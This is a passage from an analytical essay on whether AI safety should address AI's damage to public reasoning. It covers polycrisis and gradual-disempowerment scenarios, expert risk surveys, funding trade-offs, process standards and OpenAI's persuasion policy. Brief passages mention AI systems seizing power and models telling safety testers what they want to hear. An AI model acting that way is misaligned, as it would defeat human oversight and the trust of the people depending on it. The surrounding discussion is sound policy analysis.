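Epistemic harm matters most to the claim about interaction. Bales describes four ways in which AI could leave a society less able to deal with problems in general. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who can buy protection from AI's harms might see little reason to prevent them. Disinformation could leave people ignorant and distrustful, and divide them into groups that can't work out the truth together.

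Bales then describes three ways this could end in existential catastrophe. A few people or states could gain so much power that nobody could remove them. Governments and companies could hand over so many decisions to AI that humans no longer steered society. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier in a society already in crisis. Poor public reasoning would contribute to all three by making it harder for people to recognise the danger and agree on what to do.

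Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and compares the exercise to NASA's work on how a space mission could fail. The paper deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, so it leaves out most ways AI could help or one harm could reduce another. For example, Bales mentions in a footnote that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other harms. Focusing on failures is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it can't show whether AI will, on balance, make societies less able to cope.

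### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an existential catastrophe that could happen without a triggering event or a plot by AI systems. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

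If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. States that live on oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't. Economic power can also buy political influence, so a loss of human influence in one area would spread to others. Eventually people might be unable to affect what happens to them, or even to get food and shelter.

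Culture is the part of this argument that involves damage to public reasoning. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Ideas that AI systems created and passed to one another wouldn't have that limit. AI could also produce appealing conspiracy theories faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned resistance cultural "antibodies", and point out that society took decades to become more aware of dangers such as spam and online radicalization. Marchal and colleagues add that people may gradually become disempowered as they rely more on AI agents to process information.

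Even so, damage to public reasoning is less central here than it may seem. Citizens who understood what was happening might still be unable to stop it once the state no longer needed them. Good public reasoning would matter most earlier, while people still had enough influence to change course. But even at that stage, each company or country might fear falling behind if it held back alone.

Kulveit and colleagues say there is a substantial risk of eventual disempowerment, which "could plausibly lead to human extinction", but do not estimate how likely either is. They also say nobody has a plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. In October 2026, CBS News brought the idea to a wider audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

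Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The criticism is fair about emphasis but overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to turn government policy and public opinion against such efforts. Jedlička does not find resistance especially reassuring, because the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict before it arrives.

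### The dependency argument

People can resist a danger effectively only if they can tell what it is and agree on what to do. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang and colleagues apply this point to all dangers, including those that don't come from AI. They argue that manipulation, cognitive offloading and feedback loops probably amplify one another, and that humanity's ability to deal with any danger may depend on how well its institutions withstand the damage to public reasoning. The paper's 30 authors include Kasirzadeh, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Hackenburg, Lin and Costello, who ran several of the main experiments on persuasion.

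One can set out the argument as four premises and two conclusions:

1. To avoid a catastrophe, a society usually has to notice the danger, agree that it is serious and keep up a response.
2. A society can't do this reliably unless it reasons well collectively.
3. AI could seriously damage collective reasoning, for long enough to coincide with a grave danger.
4. Therefore AI could make many kinds of catastrophe more likely, including those that AI itself causes.
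5. AI safety should address anything AI does that makes catastrophe substantially more likely.
6. Therefore AI safety should address damage to collective reasoning.

The argument has a gap, because the fourth step gives only "more likely" while the fifth requires "substantially more likely". Yang and colleagues say only that humanity's ability to handle risks "may depend" on its epistemic resilience. They also think AI could do more than any earlier tool to improve public reasoning, though not by default.

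### Experts and publics

The first two premises may overstate how much the public matters. A small number of specialists control many of the worst dangers. Inspectors keep track of fissile material, and an internal group at OpenAI advises its leadership on whether a model is too dangerous to release. These specialists can do their work even if voters don't understand the science. A country with terrible public debate might therefore still control biological weapons well.

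A defender of the argument can reply that experts also reason as a group and may use the same AI assistants as everyone else. If all the members of a scientific panel consulted one model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, as the voters did in the jury example. But the panel could remedy this by requiring its members to write down their own judgments before they consult an assistant, which would be easier than improving a whole country's debates.

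Experts also depend on politicians for money and authority, and voters can elect a government that ignores expert advice. Controlling some dangers also requires mass cooperation. Officials need the public's help to vaccinate a country, though not to guard a laboratory. The premises are therefore strong for pandemics and gradual disempowerment, and weaker for dangers that a few institutions can control.

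### Recovery from earlier disruptions

One objection to the third premise is that printing and broadcasting also spread propaganda and falsehood, and societies eventually learned to live with these technologies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies only carried what people thought, while AI could replace human thinking in every part of culture. If they are right, the past is a poor guide to what will happen, but that does not show that societies will fail to recover.

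A better reply is that even temporary damage could lead to catastrophe. Europe went through more than a century of religious conflict between Martin Luther's protest of 1517 and the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and printed pamphlets helped spread it, but nobody had nuclear weapons or engineered viruses then. A society that reasoned badly for only 15 years might, during that time, face a danger that it had one chance to handle, and that danger would cause the irreversible harm. This makes the dependency argument more credible than arguments that require public reasoning to collapse for good, such as the one in *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, where people defer more and more to AI systems until the pattern becomes too stable to change.

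It is also unclear whether AI will make public reasoning worse. *AI for epistemics* argues that both improvements and declines tend to reinforce themselves. People with good tools for reasoning can more easily recognise and build better ones, as happened in the Scientific Revolution. Cults keep their members misinformed by cutting them off from friends who might ask questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar downward spiral, in which people need to verify more of what they see but trust fact-checkers less.

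The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse expect competition to push AI in a good direction, because users will prefer honest models. *Beware epistemic collapse* disputes this and predicts that some people will believe everything AI tells them while others reject all of it. The experiments on flattery gave mixed results on what users prefer, so they don't clearly support either side.

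### Whether the argument includes too much

Bad schools, corruption and loneliness may also make a society worse at handling danger. If contributing to catastrophe is enough to make something a safety problem, almost any social ill will qualify.

The fifth step limits the argument to what AI does, which excludes bad schools but not unemployment caused by AI, one of Bales's own examples. Someone who adopted the catastrophic definition to keep the field small would then have to include labour economics as well as public reasoning.

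Defenders could say that epistemic harm is special because it stops people from noticing their other problems. A well-informed country with high unemployment can see what is wrong and vote for a remedy. But a country whose hospitals have run out of beds can't treat its patients, however well its citizens reason. A stronger reply is to accept that many harms qualify and ask how much each adds to the risk, and how much of that anyone could prevent.

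### How much risk it might add

Nobody has measured how far a decline in public reasoning raises the risk of catastrophe, but an invented example shows which numbers matter. Suppose a country faces five independent dangers over thirty years. Each has a 10% chance of arising. If one arises, the country's response has a 10% chance of failing, which would result in catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)⁵, or about 4.9%.

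Now suppose damage to public reasoning makes the response fail more often. The country could either repair the damage completely or eliminate one of the five dangers.

| Failure rate after the damage | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Reduction from repairing the damage | Reduction from eliminating one danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5.4% | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
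| 15% | 7.3% | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |

Repairing public reasoning helps with all five dangers, so it can be worth more than eliminating any one of them. But if the damage raises the failure rate by only one percentage point, eliminating one danger does about twice as much good as repairing public reasoning. The better choice therefore depends on a difference of a few percentage points in the failure rate, and on how hard each is to achieve, since nobody knows how to restore a country's public reasoning completely.

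Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the combined effects of many small disruptions may be too complex to predict, but argues that this is a reason to monitor the disruptions and simulate how they interact. Simulations could show which assumptions matter most, but researchers would still have to measure how often emergency responses fail. Catastrophes are too rare to provide much data, so researchers could instead compare the responses of well-informed and badly informed communities to smaller emergencies, such as floods and local outbreaks.

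### A failed vaccination campaign

Suppose terrorists release a virus in a country of 50 million people. An existing vaccine protects 95% of those who take it. If no one were immune, each infected person would infect three others.

If 75% of the population takes the vaccine before the virus spreads, each case leads to about 0.86 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If only 65% takes it, each case leads to about 1.15 new ones. In a simple model where everyone mixes evenly and takes no other precautions, the virus infects about 9% of the population, or 4.7 million people, and kills 47,000 of them if its fatality rate is 1%.

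Damage to public reasoning could account for the missing ten percentage points. Suppose that over several years, people have come to ask the same few assistants which health claims to believe. Each year, researchers plant errors in an assistant's answers and measure the share of users who notice, which falls from 50% to 30%. When the outbreak begins, a rumour spreads that the vaccine causes infertility, and some assistants repeat it. The health ministry issues a correction, but many people no longer know whether to trust the ministry.

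| Link in the scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People notice fewer of an assistant's errors | Wrong advice misleads people in experiments, but no study here has tracked a decline over years |
| The rumour convinces many people | Chatbots can spread false beliefs in experiments, though a corrective conversation can reverse the effect |
| Fewer people take the vaccine | Nothing here shows that AI has reduced vaccination |
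| The outbreak grows instead of dying out | Standard epidemic arithmetic, given the assumed figures |
| The outbreak overloads hospitals and government | Covid did this in Britain |
| Society never recovers | None |

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) supports the first link. In the study, people given wrong AI advice answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, yet were nearly twice as confident. However, the researchers had chosen questions that the AI got wrong, so the result doesn't show how often assistants mislead people in daily life.

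The link between belief and vaccination is the weakest one before the final step. In the persuasion experiments, most effects faded within months. But in an outbreak, people have to decide within weeks, when the effects may not yet have faded.

The government could also interrupt the chain by requiring vaccination or closing schools without waiting for the public to agree, provided enough people obeyed. The developers of the assistants could correct the answer for all their users within a day. A rumour that had spread only among neighbours would be much harder to correct.

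With 47,000 deaths, the outbreak would easily count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. It could become one if the virus were far deadlier and the response failed in most countries at once, or if the outbreak left societies too weak to survive a later danger. But a deadlier virus might also frighten more people into taking the vaccine, despite what they had heard about infertility.

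## The case for keeping the focus narrow

One argument for a narrow focus is that attention and money are limited. A government that feared a disease outbreak could spend money on vaccines and laboratory security, or on studying how chatbots affect what people believe about vaccines. Someone may accept that poor public reasoning can lead to catastrophe and still think the laboratories should get the next million pounds. Defenders of a narrow field also argue that a second concern would distract people from catastrophe, that nobody could check a promise to protect public reasoning, and that judging how the public reasons means taking sides in politics.

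### Limited attention

The argument from limited attention has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI safety has few people and little money for the size of its task.
2. It should use them where an extra person or dollar does the most good.
3. An extra person or dollar does more good against catastrophic misuse and misalignment than against damage to public reasoning.
4. Therefore AI safety should concentrate on catastrophic misuse and misalignment.

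The evidence for the first premise is good. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, with about $1 billion a year. Climate change attracts about $1.6 trillion a year. In its list of problems, 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work to reduce AI risks of any kind.

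To test the third premise, 80,000 Hours and others in effective altruism multiply three quantities. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more person or dollar adds, which is larger when few people already work on the problem.

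Preventing catastrophes has an obvious advantage in scale. 80,000 Hours calculates that cutting the chance of a disaster that could kill everyone by one percentage point is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives. Work on public reasoning could provide some of this benefit if it made such disasters less likely, but nobody has measured how much it would reduce the risk.

Neglectedness can make up for a smaller scale. In the invented example below, a funder has an extra $10 million, and each doubling of spending on a problem solves the same share of it.

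| Use of the extra $10 million | Good from solving the whole problem | Current spending | Share solved by doubling spending | Good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | 100 units | $1 billion | 10% | 0.14 units |
| Public reasoning | 20 units | $50 million | 5% | 0.26 units |
| Public reasoning, if progress is harder | 20 units | $50 million | 1% | 0.05 units |
| Public reasoning, if related work counts | 20 units | $1 billion | 5% | 0.01 units |

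The money raises spending on catastrophic misuse by 1%, or about 0.014 of a doubling, which solves about 0.14% of the problem. It raises spending on public reasoning by 20%, or about 0.26 of a doubling, which solves about 1.3% of a problem one-fifth as large. Public reasoning is the better use of the money in the second row. It would be the worse use if progress were much harder, or if the work that journalists and political scientists already do counted as work on the same problem. So the third premise depends mainly on tractability and on who else is doing the work.

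### How 80,000 Hours ranks the alternatives

80,000 Hours does not rank damage to public reasoning itself. The closest entry on its list is AI-enhanced decision making, which means building AI tools that help people find the truth and cooperate, such as fact-checkers, forecasting systems and tools that verify whether countries are keeping an agreement. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* rates this work "Sometimes recommended" and says a reader might do even more good on a top-priority problem. It reports that only a handful of projects are building such tools and suggests that a few hundred people should join them for now.

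80,000 Hours is cautious largely because it is unclear how tractable the work is. Nobody knows which projects will help, and jobs are scarce, so people may have to start their own organisations. Companies may also build the tools anyway for profit, so a volunteer's effort would add little. 80,000 Hours replies that the market will probably supply forecasts for financial traders but not tools for reasoning about ethics, and that getting a useful tool even a few months sooner could matter if dangerous AI is close. Better forecasting and negotiation could also help people with bad aims, but it guesses that such people are rare and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation.

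The 80,000 Hours ranking of problems is weaker support for a narrow field than it may seem. The website lists AI-enhanced decision making under "Emerging priorities", below "Core problems" such as power-seeking AI and engineered pandemics, but it lists catastrophic AI misuse under "Emerging priorities" too. The entry on decision making is also about useful new tools, whereas much of the work discussed here would fix faults in assistants that people already use. Someone could doubt that anyone can build a good AI negotiator and still want developers to reduce flattery in existing assistants.

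80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems once included a broader entry on improving how institutions make decisions. According to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), the organisation removed this and other "meta" problems because they were ways of solving problems in general and were hard to compare with specific ones. The same is true of public reasoning if its main value is that it helps people deal with pandemics, wars and AI. In that case, it does not fit naturally on a list of separate problems, and its absence is only weak evidence of how important it is.

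80,000 Hours doesn't claim much precision for its ranking either. It stopped giving problems numerical weights, according to a reply in the forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, because the estimates didn't drive its views and made them look more exact than they were. Its list says it is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in some ways. The ranking is an informed judgment by people who give great weight to future generations and expect AI to transform the world soon. It favours a small, experimental effort on public reasoning over none.

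### What 272 experts considered most severe

A larger and more varied group of experts ranked harms from false information close to the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

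The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected things to get by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective measures. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody adds safeguards:

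| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

False information here means falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. The survey treated deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared reality as separate risks, and both were common choices when all the experts, whatever their specialism, chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues report that 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 22.1% disinformation and influence, and 21.6% the loss of a shared reality, the same share as chose dangerous capabilities. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but only twentieth for severity.

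Many specialists, then, do not regard information harms as minor. But defenders of the narrow view can point to the last column of the table, where false information is well behind weapons. The effect of safeguards also slightly favours their view. Experts thought practical measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by about nine percentage points, to 12%. No risk fell below 5%, so the same measures could have cut the chance for false information by at most eight points. Saeri and colleagues warn that such differences do not show how tractable each risk is, since a risk that starts higher has further to fall. They did not ask which remedies would work or what they would cost.

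The scale also favored information harms, because it put a "global breakdown of truth and trust" and the worldwide collapse of democracy at the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. Someone who cares mainly about deaths would rank those two harms lower, though someone who thinks a global loss of democracy is worse than a million deaths could object that the scale undervalued it.

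The experts may also have disagreed about what counts as false information. One who expected it to cause catastrophic losses cited the cost of scams, although the survey had a separate entry for fraud. The same expert doubted that any amount of money could keep losses from AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. If that were right, spending money on false information would be a poor choice even though the problem is severe.

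The survey's respondents study AI risks, and many were rating their own subject. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, so the order of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages. Even the order means little where the averages differ by a few hundredths of a point. The survey supports looking into information harms, but it doesn't justify funding them equally.

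### Whether other people already do the work

Political scientists study propaganda, reporters check politicians' claims and media regulators supervise broadcasters. In 2023, American foundations launched Press Forward, promising more than $500 million over five years for local news. AI safety researchers have no special skill at running local news organisations. If all this counts as work on the same problem, public reasoning is far from neglected, and an extra AI researcher might do more good elsewhere.

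The best reply is that outsiders cannot do some of the work. A political scientist can show that a chatbot flatters people, but only its developer can retrain it. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, it changed what hundreds of millions of people heard, which no newspaper could have done. The experts in the Delphi study gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for nearly every risk. One expert compared AI developers to social media platforms, calling the platforms "the best point of intervention" against misinformation.

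Biological weapons show that a problem can belong to several fields at once. Health ministries, armies and intelligence agencies worked on them long before chatbots existed. 80,000 Hours estimates spending on preventing the worst pandemics at up to $10 billion a year, several times what goes to AI alignment and control. People still expect AI companies to test their models for biological risks. The companies do the part of the work that requires a model, while others work on vaccines.

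The same division of labour would give AI safety a fairly small part in protecting public reasoning. Its researchers could measure and reduce flattery by models, find out why models give one side worse information, and study what happens when millions of people consult the same system. They would leave school lessons on judging sources to teachers, and floods of public comments mostly to the agencies that receive them. A summary page for the Delphi study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also says that some problems may need competition policy and other reforms as well as safeguards on models. Limited attention is therefore a good reason for AI safety not to take on all of public reasoning, but it doesn't justify ignoring the part that depends on how developers build their models.

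### Whether one concern distracts from another

Defenders of a narrow field fear that talk of present harms distracts people from the risk of extinction, just as critics of AI safety fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Yudkowsky told Semafor in 2024 that he suspected people who worked on AI bias of broadening the vocabulary to end efforts to prevent extinction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, *PNAS*, 2025) tested the critics' claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some read about catastrophe, some about present harms such as bias, and some about benefits, and then they rated how worried they were about various risks.

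In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. The experiments were large and preregistered, so they are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people worry less about other harms, but they do not show what years of coverage would do.

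The experiments tested whether attention to catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They provide very little evidence about the narrow view's concern that work on present harms may take resources away from work on catastrophe, which are controlled by funders, companies and researchers rather than the public.

People can become more worried about flattery without becoming less worried about bioweapons, but money and staff time are limited, so work on one harm can displace work on another. A foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to research on flattery and all of it to research on bioweapons. A company's safety committee with two days before a launch has only one day left for weapons tests if it spends the other on political bias.

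Budgets aren't always fixed, though. A foundation set up to support democracy might fund research on chatbots even though it would never have funded research on viruses. Some research also helps with both kinds of harm. A method that stops a model from giving users the answers they want to hear might also stop it from doing the same with safety testers, which matters a great deal to people who fear misalignment.

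Grant records would provide better evidence than surveys. Researchers could compare how spending on catastrophic risks changed at funders that began to support work on public reasoning and at similar funders that did not. They could also check whether the people hired by new teams came from work on catastrophe or from universities and newspapers. Without such a study, both sides are guessing about how much money and staff one kind of work takes from the other.

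### Promises that nobody can check

Suppose an AI company promises not to release a model that would seriously damage public reasoning. Sceptics would say the promise is empty, because a commitment restrains a company only if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. To judge that, outsiders need an agreed measure of the damage, a threshold, and a safeguard that the company must apply once a model crosses the threshold. Researchers who study collective epistemics have not agreed on any of these, so the company could release any model and claim to have kept its promise. The promise might also do harm, because the company could get credit for caution it had not shown.

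This is a strong objection to the promise as worded. But a company could make a more modest promise about its model, limited to behaviour that anyone can test.

| Behaviour | Test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pressure | Object to correct answers and count how many the model abandons | Whether users would have believed the wrong answer |
| Uneven treatment | Make the same request for opposing sides and compare the quality of the answers | Errors that affect both sides equally |
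| Overconfidence | Compare stated confidence with accuracy on questions that have known answers | Questions that nobody can settle |
| Poor use of sources | Check whether each cited source supports the claim | Good sources that the model left out |
| Sameness | Ask one open question a thousand times and count the distinct arguments | What people read elsewhere |

Some of these tests already exist. Naveed and Fain used a version of the first. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of uneven treatment with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair with one request from the left and one from the right. The most even-handed model treated both sides alike in 97% of pairs and the least even-handed in 66%. Anthropic used its own model Claude as the main judge, which is a weakness, but it released the questions so others can repeat the test.

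Whether outsiders can enforce a promise depends partly on sample size. Suppose a company's current model sticks to a correct answer under pressure 80% of the time, and the company promises that the next one will do no worse. An outside group tests the new model and gets 76%. If the group asked each model 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about eight points, so the company can plausibly blame chance. Asking each model 2,000 questions is still cheap and reduces the margin to about 2.6 points, too small for chance to be a plausible explanation.

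A company that promises to do no worse than its last model also avoids having to say how much flattery is too much. But a decline of one point per release would be too small to detect, so the declines could add up unnoticed. The company could prevent this by comparing every new model with the same old one.

More seriously, nobody has shown how well these tests predict the harm. A model might pass all five, and the public might still come to rely on it so heavily that few people could check its answers. Companies could also train their models to do well on the tests without making them much better in real conversations. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that tests for biological weapons can also predict harm poorly. But researchers in biology at least agree on the outcome they are trying to predict, which is whether someone can make the weapon. Researchers who study public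 reasoning would first have to agree on an outcome, such as how many planted errors a group of users catches.

The objection is a good reason not to let a vague idea of epistemic harm delay a product, but it is a weak argument against research, which is how people develop measures of that harm. Companies can also still publish test results with each model.

### Who would judge good reasoning

Research on harms to collective reasoning requires someone to decide what counts as good public reasoning. Chemists of every political party will give much the same answer about whether a model can help make nerve gas, but they may disagree about whether it has misled people about immigration. A company or government with the power to settle such questions could claim to protect public reasoning but damage it by favouring its own side.

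Even honest judges would be a problem, because their mistakes could spread widely. A newspaper that misjudges a question misleads its own readers, and its rivals can say so. If the developer of the most popular assistant misjudged the same question and trained the assistant accordingly, hundreds of millions of people would hear the same mistake. As the jury example showed, shared errors can badly affect a group's decisions.

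Some people also argue for a narrow focus on tactical grounds. In March 2024, after a panel of the committee that advised the White House on AI, one attendee told Semafor that a broad definition mixed inherently political subjects, such as content moderation, with unpolitical ones, such as bioweapons, and risked making conservatives see all AI safety as "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and some people in the field feared that such incidents would discredit the rest of their work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute recommended plainer language: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

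Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the broad definition came first and the narrow one was new. She added that addressing many of the harms it covered had some support from both parties, citing young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. Her examples are good, but they are all harms to identifiable people. Misinformation is a harder case, because each party thinks the other is the main source of it.

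### American policy since 2025

Events soon gave the warning some support. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed an order against federal censorship, in which he accused the previous government of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. In April the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, began cancelling grants for work on misinformation. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House told the government's standards agency, NIST, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use this framework voluntarily to manage their systems' risks.

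But the government largely continued to support work on catastrophic risks. In 2024 NIST published a supplement on generative AI that listed twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons and damage to "information integrity". The Action Plan still asked the government to lead in testing advanced models for risks from cyberattacks and from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which suggests that one political subject does not discredit everything associated with it. The government did drop the word "safety" in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

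The American experience shows that research on misinformation is politically fragile, and that a change of government can end it within months. It is weaker evidence that such research harms work on weapons. A sensible precaution would be to give the two kinds of work separate names, staff and budgets, as Aguirre's advice implies, so that an attack on one does less damage to the other. Funders could still regard both as AI safety.

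The same government also demonstrated the danger of letting officials judge good reasoning. On the day it published the Action Plan, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Parts of the order are hard to fault, such as the requirement that models acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. But it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and names no comparable dogma on the right. A left-wing government could issue an order with the opposite bias, and a requirement of neutrality would not protect anyone from either.

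### Standards for process instead of verdicts

One reply to the argument from neutrality is that a standard can govern how a model reaches and presents an answer without specifying the answer. It could require a model to cite sources that support its claims, express no more confidence than its track record of accuracy justifies, and treat opposing sides alike.

Calibration has an exact measure, the Brier score, and a Democrat and a Republican would calculate the same figure. The score is the average squared difference between the probability the model gave each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. Suppose a model says it is 80% sure of each of 100 claims, and 60 of them are true. Its score is 0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)², or 0.28. If it had said 60% each time, its score would have been 0.24, so its overconfidence made its score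 worse.

The origin of Covid is a good test of this reply, because people have already tried to impose verdicts on it. Some scientists think the virus passed to people from animals, probably at a market in Wuhan. Others suspect it escaped from a laboratory there. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said the virus was man-made, and stopped in May, when the American government was taking the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously. By 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, though with low confidence. That June, an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information China had withheld. By then the White House had put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin.

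A standard based on particular conclusions would have served users badly, whoever wrote it. A chatbot following Facebook's rule of early 2021 might have had to dismiss an idea that the CIA later came to favour, while a rule based on the White House page might have required it to dismiss the conclusion of the World Health Organization's experts.

Standards for process do better, because a checker can test some of them without knowing where the virus came from. The checker can look up whether the CIA and the expert group said what the chatbot reports, including that the CIA had low confidence. The checker can also ask the question once as a believer in the laboratory leak and once as a sceptic, and see whether the chatbot's estimate shifts toward the user's view. Calibration is harder to check, because nobody can score a prediction about a question that may never be settled. A checker can only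 test whether the chatbot is right about 70% of the time when it says "70%" about scientific questions that *have* been settled, and trust its estimate on this one somewhat more or less as a result.

Even so, these standards require some judgment. In March 2020 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. An even-handed chatbot should give this idea less space than the other two, because there is no good evidence for it. But someone has to make that judgment, and also decide how much weight spies deserve compared with virologists. Such decisions are easier to defend than a ruling on the virus's origin, because they can rest on the evidence offered and on each source's past accuracy, but a biased judge could still abuse them.

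A panel of people who usually disagree could make these decisions, much as Community Notes requires agreement between raters with different views. The panel would probably be slow and might fail to agree on the most divisive subjects. In those cases, a company could publish the panel's disagreement and leave the model's answer unchanged.

Doing nothing would not be neutral either. A chatbot has to say something when people ask it about Covid, and its developer has already influenced the answer through its choice of training data, raters and sources. The practical question is whether outsiders can test that influence. This is a good reason for companies to publish tests of their models and for outside researchers to run their own, but it does not justify a government in punishing a company for the results, since officials would then have a reason to rewrite the tests.

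That danger is greatest in the choice of sources. Until November 2025, a web page of America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency then changed the page to say that this claim was not based on evidence, although large studies in several countries had found no link and their findings had not changed. A chatbot that followed a rule to trust the national health agency would have changed its answer overnight, while one that had to cite the studies themselves would not have.

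## Where companies and governments have drawn the line

In April 2025, OpenAI decided it would no longer hold back a model for being too persuasive. Five months later, Google decided it might delay a model for that reason. Other companies and governments have chosen which harms to public reasoning they will act on. Some of these choices can delay a release, while others affect only how a company trains its models or what researchers study.

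### Opposite decisions on persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the gravest risks from AI. In a statement for the British government's 2023 AI summit, it listed persuasion among the risks it intended to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that copy themselves. Its first Preparedness Framework, published that December, had four levels of persuasive ability. A model at the top level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower.

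OpenAI also tested how persuasive its models were. One test used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and compared a model's replies with those of human users. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model was more persuasive than roughly 80–90% of the human writers. It rated o1 "medium" risk for persuasion, which allowed the release.

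The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, but not persuasion, to the Research Categories, for which it promises to develop better measures. Dropping persuasion removed a release condition and left the topic without a research commitment in the framework, although OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on users' emotional wellbeing.

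OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking, and argued that many of the risks need solutions at the level of society. It did not explain which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion may fail on severity, since a manipulated election need not kill anyone. It may also fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because people can change their minds again. Measurability is a less obvious problem because OpenAI had been publishing test results, though winning arguments on Reddit is weak evidence that a model could help a campaign do serious damage.

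OpenAI now relies on rules and monitoring instead. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations. These measures mostly act against particular customers after a model is released, and they can come late. By the time OpenAI exposed the Iranian operatives who had invented seven journalists, real news outlets had published some of their stories.

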